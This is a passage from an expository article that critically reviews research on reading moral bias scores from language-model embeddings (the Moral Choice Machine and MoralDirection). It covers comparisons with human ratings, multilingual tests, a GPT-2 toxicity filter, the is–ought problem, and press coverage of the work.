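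| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Harming people | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The clearest mismatch is "eating meat", which the model scored −0.6 and the online group rated 0.8. The model scored "helping old people" barely above neutral, though nearly everyone approves of it. The two groups of people also disagree about meat and guns, so no single score could match both.

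The online answers also contain some noise. A score of −0.8 for killing people means about one in ten participants said yes, and −0.6 for harming people means about one in five did. The most likely reason is careless answering, even though the researchers had already removed 48 of the original 282 participants for getting control questions wrong or giving mostly the same answer.

(The paper also reports a significance test showing that context changes people's judgments. That is surely true, but the test couldn't have failed. It used the absolute difference between the ratings of, say, "kill" and "kill time", and absolute differences are never negative. The reported statistic, 2278, is exactly the maximum for 67 non-zero differences.)

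An analysis in the supplement comes closest to testing the 2019 method against human opinion. With USE and the original questions and answers, the scores correlated significantly with the students' ratings, but the correlation did not exceed 0.7, the threshold for "strong". Replacing USE with Sentence-BERT raised the correlation, and MoralDirection raised it further. The original scores therefore contained some information about what people approve of, but the high correlations came from a later method and a better encoder.

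MoralDirection also worked to some extent on longer descriptions. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on 966 pairs of similar statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The more acceptable statement scored higher in 84% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also used it to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, removing possible next words that would push the text's score below a threshold. The share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%, according to an automatic toxicity detector.

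### Other languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues tested MoralDirection in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese, using machine translations of the verbs and questions. When they averaged a model's word-level embeddings, most of the correlations with the human ratings disappeared. After they trained the models to produce sentence embeddings, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages.

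The human ratings came from the 2021 online group, which had no participants specifically from Arabic- or Czech-speaking countries. A high correlation for Arabic therefore means agreement with that international sample, whose views may differ from those of Arabic speakers. Hämmerl and colleagues found differences between languages, but these didn't necessarily match differences in human opinion. They also found that the models relied heavily on individual words and misread negation, as the Moral Choice Machine had.

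### Asking models directly

Researchers can now ask a language model moral questions directly, in ordinary words. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked models to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 9, how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates correlated with the average human rating at about 0.94 and were closer to it than the ratings of any of the 555 participants, although the participants were giving their own opinions and not trying to predict the average. An embedding distance shows only that a question lies closer to one answer than to another, not why. A direct question can specify the situation, the scale and whose opinion the model should estimate, and the result is the judgment a user would receive.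 Researchers can also ask for the model's own rating, though such ratings are still sensitive to wording. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) had models rate the moral acceptability of situations from 1 to 7, and for most models, adding positive emotions to a description raised the rating and adding negative ones lowered it.

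## Whether the scores describe moral opinion or say what is right

A survey could test the descriptive claim that most people think lying is wrong, but it couldn't settle the normative claim that lying is wrong. Moral bias scores come from text that people have written, so they can measure opinion at most. But Jentzsch and colleagues were also interested in how machines should behave. They begin their abstract with the danger of letting machines choose whether to kill humans, then ask how to equip machines to learn moral choices.

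### Morals, ethics and rules

Jentzsch and colleagues use "morals" for an individual's right and wrong and "ethics" for the system of right and wrong that a social group sets. They narrow the subject to deontological ethics, a family of theories that judge an action by rules and duties rather than by its results. A deontologist might hold that breaking a promise is wrong even when it would leave everyone slightly better off. The main rivals are consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person one should be. Jentzsch and colleagues treat norms as universal rules about what to do and what not to do, and admit that this is a "rather basic implementation" of morality.

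The abstract's claim to extract "deontological ethical reasoning" is too strong. Jentzsch and colleagues set out to measure the "general social acceptance of actions", which is a fact about a society. Deontology is a theory about what makes actions right, and most deontologists would deny that an action becomes right because people accept it. The method also produces only one number per action, without a rule or an argument, and that number doesn't separate deontological reasons from others. Some writers condemn murder because it breaks a rule and others because it causes suffering, but both groups put "murder" in disapproving sentences.

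Jentzsch and colleagues support the connection between acceptance and morality by citing a 2018 psychological study by Lindström and colleagues, which suggested that moral norms depend largely on what people perceive as common convention. If that is right, text that reflects conventions should also reflect moral views. But the finding concerns how people come to hold those views and doesn't show whether the views are correct.

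### What the ten questions ask

Jentzsch and colleagues say that they capture morals, and not only ethics, because their questions use "Should I" instead of "Should one". But only three of the ten questions are in the first person ("Should I", "Shall I" and "May I"), and the other seven begin with "Is it". Even in those three, "I" doesn't refer to anyone in particular, because the encoder learned from the writing of many people and doesn't keep their views separate. By the paper's own definitions, the score is therefore closer to ethics than to morals. Jentzsch and colleagues partly concede this when they say that they will often write "moral" although they touch on both.

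The questions also concern different things, including permission ("Is it allowed to"), advice ("Is it recommended to"), manners ("Is it polite to") and excellence ("Is it exemplary to"). If a clear yes counts as 1 and a clear no as −1, hiding a refugee from a brutal police force totals 0 on the permission and excellence questions, because it is exemplary but not allowed. Picking one's nose also totals 0, because it is allowed but not exemplary, yet almost nobody would call the two actions morally equal.

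Deontology needs finer distinctions than this, since it sorts actions into required, permitted and forbidden. To tell a duty from an option, one has to ask about leaving the action undone as well as about doing it:

| Action | May I do it? | May I leave it undone? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed my baby | Yes | No | Required |
| Have brunch | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Murder someone | No | Yes | Forbidden |

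None of the ten templates asks about not doing something. "Should I" comes closest to asking about duty, but people also use it for ordinary advice, as in "Should I take an umbrella?" It would be easy to add a question such as "Is it okay not to feed my baby?", but the method handles negation badly. A high score could therefore mean that an action is a duty, a kindness or merely pleasant.

### From description to instruction

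This matters mainly because Jentzsch and colleagues go beyond treating the scores as a rough summary of opinion and propose, in their conclusion, two ways to use them in machines that act.

One proposal is to remove gender stereotypes from an embedding, such as the link between "nurse" and "female", while keeping "desired" moral choices such as not killing people. They refer to a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which finds a direction in the embedding that corresponds to gender and removes it from words that should be neutral. In its simplest form, the calculation is

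$$\vec w'=\vec w-(\vec w\cdot\vec g)\,\vec g$$

where *w* is the word's embedding and *g* is a vector of length 1 along the gender direction. Suppose again that embeddings had two numbers, with gender as the horizontal direction (1, 0) and approval as the vertical direction (0, 1). If "nurse" is (3, 4), removing gender gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The same formula would work just as well on approval. If "murder" is (1, −5), removing approval gives (1, 0), and the embedding no longer contains any disapproval of murder.

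Both associations come from the same text, and the arithmetic treats them alike, so someone has to decide that one is a prejudice to delete and the other a value to keep. The word "desired" doesn't specify who desires it or on what grounds.

Rejecting a stereotype can require a moral standard, because not every stereotype is a factual error. Jentzsch and colleagues call it "wrong" to think that women are less qualified for prestigious professions, and that belief could be rejected on factual grounds alone. But their example of an association to remove is the one between "nurse" and "female", and most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues had shown that such associations closely track the real share of women in each occupation. The reason for removing this one must be that it can lead to unfair treatment, which is a moral reason.

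A more promising answer is that the text itself may supply the standard, because people also write that discrimination is wrong. That general principle could then overrule a particular association, much as people correct their own prejudices. But someone would still have to decide that the principle takes priority, and the text would have to contain it. Newspapers from a slaveholding society might contain very little condemnation of slavery.

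It may also be hard to separate the two kinds of association in practice. In the rankings that Schramowski and colleagues published in 2020, stealing a friend's boyfriend scores worse than stealing a friend's girlfriend, and lying to a boyfriend scores worse than lying to a girlfriend. Gender seems to affect the moral scores, so removing gender associations would probably change some of them. According to *The moral machine* (2020), a press release from the article's publisher, Frontiers, the researchers still hoped to find out whether removing a stereotype "that we consider to be bad" would leave the machine's moral compass unchanged. As the "we" implies, people supply the standard for judging a stereotype bad.

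The other proposal concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program might try something dangerous, so in 2018 Fulton and Platzer combined reinforcement learning with a logic for proving facts about physical systems, such as that a car will always brake in time. Jentzsch and colleagues suggest making this logic agree with the moral bias scores, so that learning becomes safe "also for moral choices", but they describe the idea in only one sentence and report no experiment on it.

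A proof guarantees only the condition that somebody has written down, so it helps when that condition is what people want, such as "the car never hits the one in front." A program proven never to take an action that scores below −0.02 could still behave terribly, because on the 2020 scores that rule would allow torturing prisoners and forbid going to church.

Schramowski and colleagues repeated both proposals in 2020 and added others. Users could revise a robot's moral bias as they taught it, or researchers could correct the odd rankings by training the encoder further on actions labeled with moral scores. These ideas seem more defensible because they openly bring in human judgment from outside the text. They also make the choice of teacher important.

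### A microscope for values

The problem of a missing standard goes away if the scores are only a way to study texts. TU Darmstadt's 2019 press release, *Developing a moral compass from human texts*, describes the embeddings of questions and answers as "a type of microscope" for the moral values in a collection of texts. The paper has the same idea, and its last suggestion is to track ethical choices over time and compare sources such as the Bible and the Pāli Canon, a collection of Buddhist scriptures. A researcher can report moral bias scores without endorsing the views they reflect, just as a historian can report that old newspapers approved of duelling without approving of it.

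This is the best case for the method, but it conflicts with the proposal to remove stereotypes. An embedding meant to guide a machine would need them removed, but anyone using the method to study newspapers from the 1950s would want them left in, since an edited embedding would misrepresent what people wrote.

If the scores describe a group's moral opinions, they should match what the group believes. Researchers could test this by retraining the encoder separately on texts by several groups whose opinions are known from surveys, then comparing the scores with the surveys. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 article includes such a test. The 2021 paper's comparison with human ratings was only a partial test, because the participants were not the people whose writing the model had learned from. In that paper, Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the opinions come from an "unknown" group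 of people. They suggest that BERT, which learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, may primarily reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century.

### A survey of the field

In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found that 61 did not define their moral terms. Only 26 mentioned an ethical theory such as deontology, and 16 of those discussed one in any detail. Vida and colleagues say that the 2019 paper and the 2020 article seem to use "moral" and "ethics" interchangeably.

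That is a fair description of how Jentzsch and colleagues write, although they did define both words and name an ethical theory, which is more than most of the field did. They didn't keep to their definitions, but the distinction they chose between morals and ethics is a bigger problem. In the terminology of Vida and colleagues, ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with human action, and morality in the descriptive sense includes both a society's code of conduct and one that an individual accepts. The "morals" and "ethics" of the 2019 paper can therefore both be descriptive. Jentzsch and colleagues never distinguish descriptive claims from normative ones, although their proposals for machines depend on moving from the first to the second.

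The survey also criticises work that ignores context. It faults the 2019 paper for looking only at whether certain words are present, and the group's three later papers for concentrating on atomic actions, meaning single verbs without context. The second criticism fits the 2019 paper better than the later ones, which all scored phrases as well.

Vida and colleagues also argue that moral judgments have no universal ground truth, meaning no agreed set of right answers to test a system against. Researchers can check a prediction of moral opinion by asking people what they think, but they have no comparable check for a judgment about what is right, and philosophers still disagree about which ethical theory is correct. A high correlation with human ratings can therefore show that a score describes opinion well, but not that it is a good guide to conduct.

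This is closely related to what philosophers call the is–ought problem. A statement about what people think implies nothing about what they ought to do without a further premise, such as "whatever most people accept is right". Few people would defend that premise for every society and period, and Jentzsch and colleagues can't rely on it either, because they want to remove some widespread attitudes.

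Vida and colleagues list ten papers that face the is–ought problem. The list includes the 2022 version of the MoralDirection paper but not the 2019 paper, perhaps because the 2019 paper's proposals for machines were only suggestions for later work. They object to models that start from descriptive data and then judge new situations. This criterion seems too broad, because predicting how people would judge a new situation is still descriptive, just as predicting an election isn't voting. The prediction becomes normative when someone treats it as settling what to do.

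### Disclaimers and a filter

Schramowski and colleagues were much more explicit about this in the MoralDirection paper than the group had been in 2019. They adopted a working definition of morality "in a descriptive sense". They wrote that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and so should not give actual advice. They also said they were not trying to teach AI systems right from wrong.

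In the same paper, though, they used the score to filter GPT-2's output, trying three thresholds. They intended −0.5 to exclude strongly negative topics such as murder and rape, and 0 to exclude everything negative, including lies and misinformation. With 0.5, they tested whether a strict threshold would push the text towards positive topics. Choosing among these thresholds is a normative decision about what a machine should write.

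This doesn't contradict the disclaimers. A company may decide that its chatbot must not be abusive and use a descriptive score to enforce that decision, just as a school can use a list of swear words without treating the list as a moral authority. The company is then responsible for the standard, and the score needs to match it. The match is imperfect. "Eating meat", at −0.6, falls below even the most lenient threshold, and a filter that excludes murder as a topic would presumably also interfere with a news report about a murder or a sentence condemning one.

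### Press coverage and Jentzsch's talk

TU Darmstadt went further than the papers in its 2019 press release, announcing that the system had developed "a human-like moral compass". The release listed five lessons: you shouldn't lie, it is better to love your parents than to rob a bank, you should not kill people, killing time is fine, and bread, not a hamster, belongs in the toaster. The 2019 paper has no yes/no score for any of them. The examples about parents and the toaster come from its table of plain cosine similarities, and the paper doesn't discuss lying.

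TU Darmstadt's German release (2019) has a bolder headline, *Künstliche Intelligenz lernt Moral vom Menschen* ("Artificial intelligence learns morality from humans"), but it explains the method more carefully. It says that the answers closer to the questions are the ones people presumably regard as morally correct, a qualification missing from the English version. Like the press office, Schramowski and colleagues used the compass metaphor, putting "Moral Compass" in the title of their own follow-up in December 2019.

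The online magazine Input, writing about the 2020 article, called it naive to assume that robots would ever emulate sound ethical decision-making. Yet it also told readers that the machines "knew" it was acceptable to kill time but not a human being. The magazine doubted the prospects of the research more than its evidence. Arguably it should have doubted the evidence more, because later language models have become very good at predicting people's moral judgments, while the evidence for the original method remains thin.

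The publicity for MoralDirection had similar problems. TU Darmstadt's *Tactful machines* (2022) reported that a language model trained on large amounts of text contains "a moral world view". It presented the model's own assessment of good and bad as an advantage and left out the researchers' warning against using models for moral advice. Its opening example of a shared moral belief was that helping the elderly is good, but MoralDirection had scored that action barely above neutral.

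The proposals and the claims about a moral compass came from the research group or the university, so they shouldn't be attributed to Jentzsch personally. On her website, Jentzsch describes the 2019 paper only as the "First introduction of the Moral Choice Machine." In August 2022 she gave a talk to gifted school students in Würzburg called *Gute KI, böse KI* ("Good AI, bad AI"). Its subtitle is the question of whether artificial intelligence can be moral or immoral. The German Aerospace Center's archive lists the talk but doesn't include its text, so her answer can't be found there.
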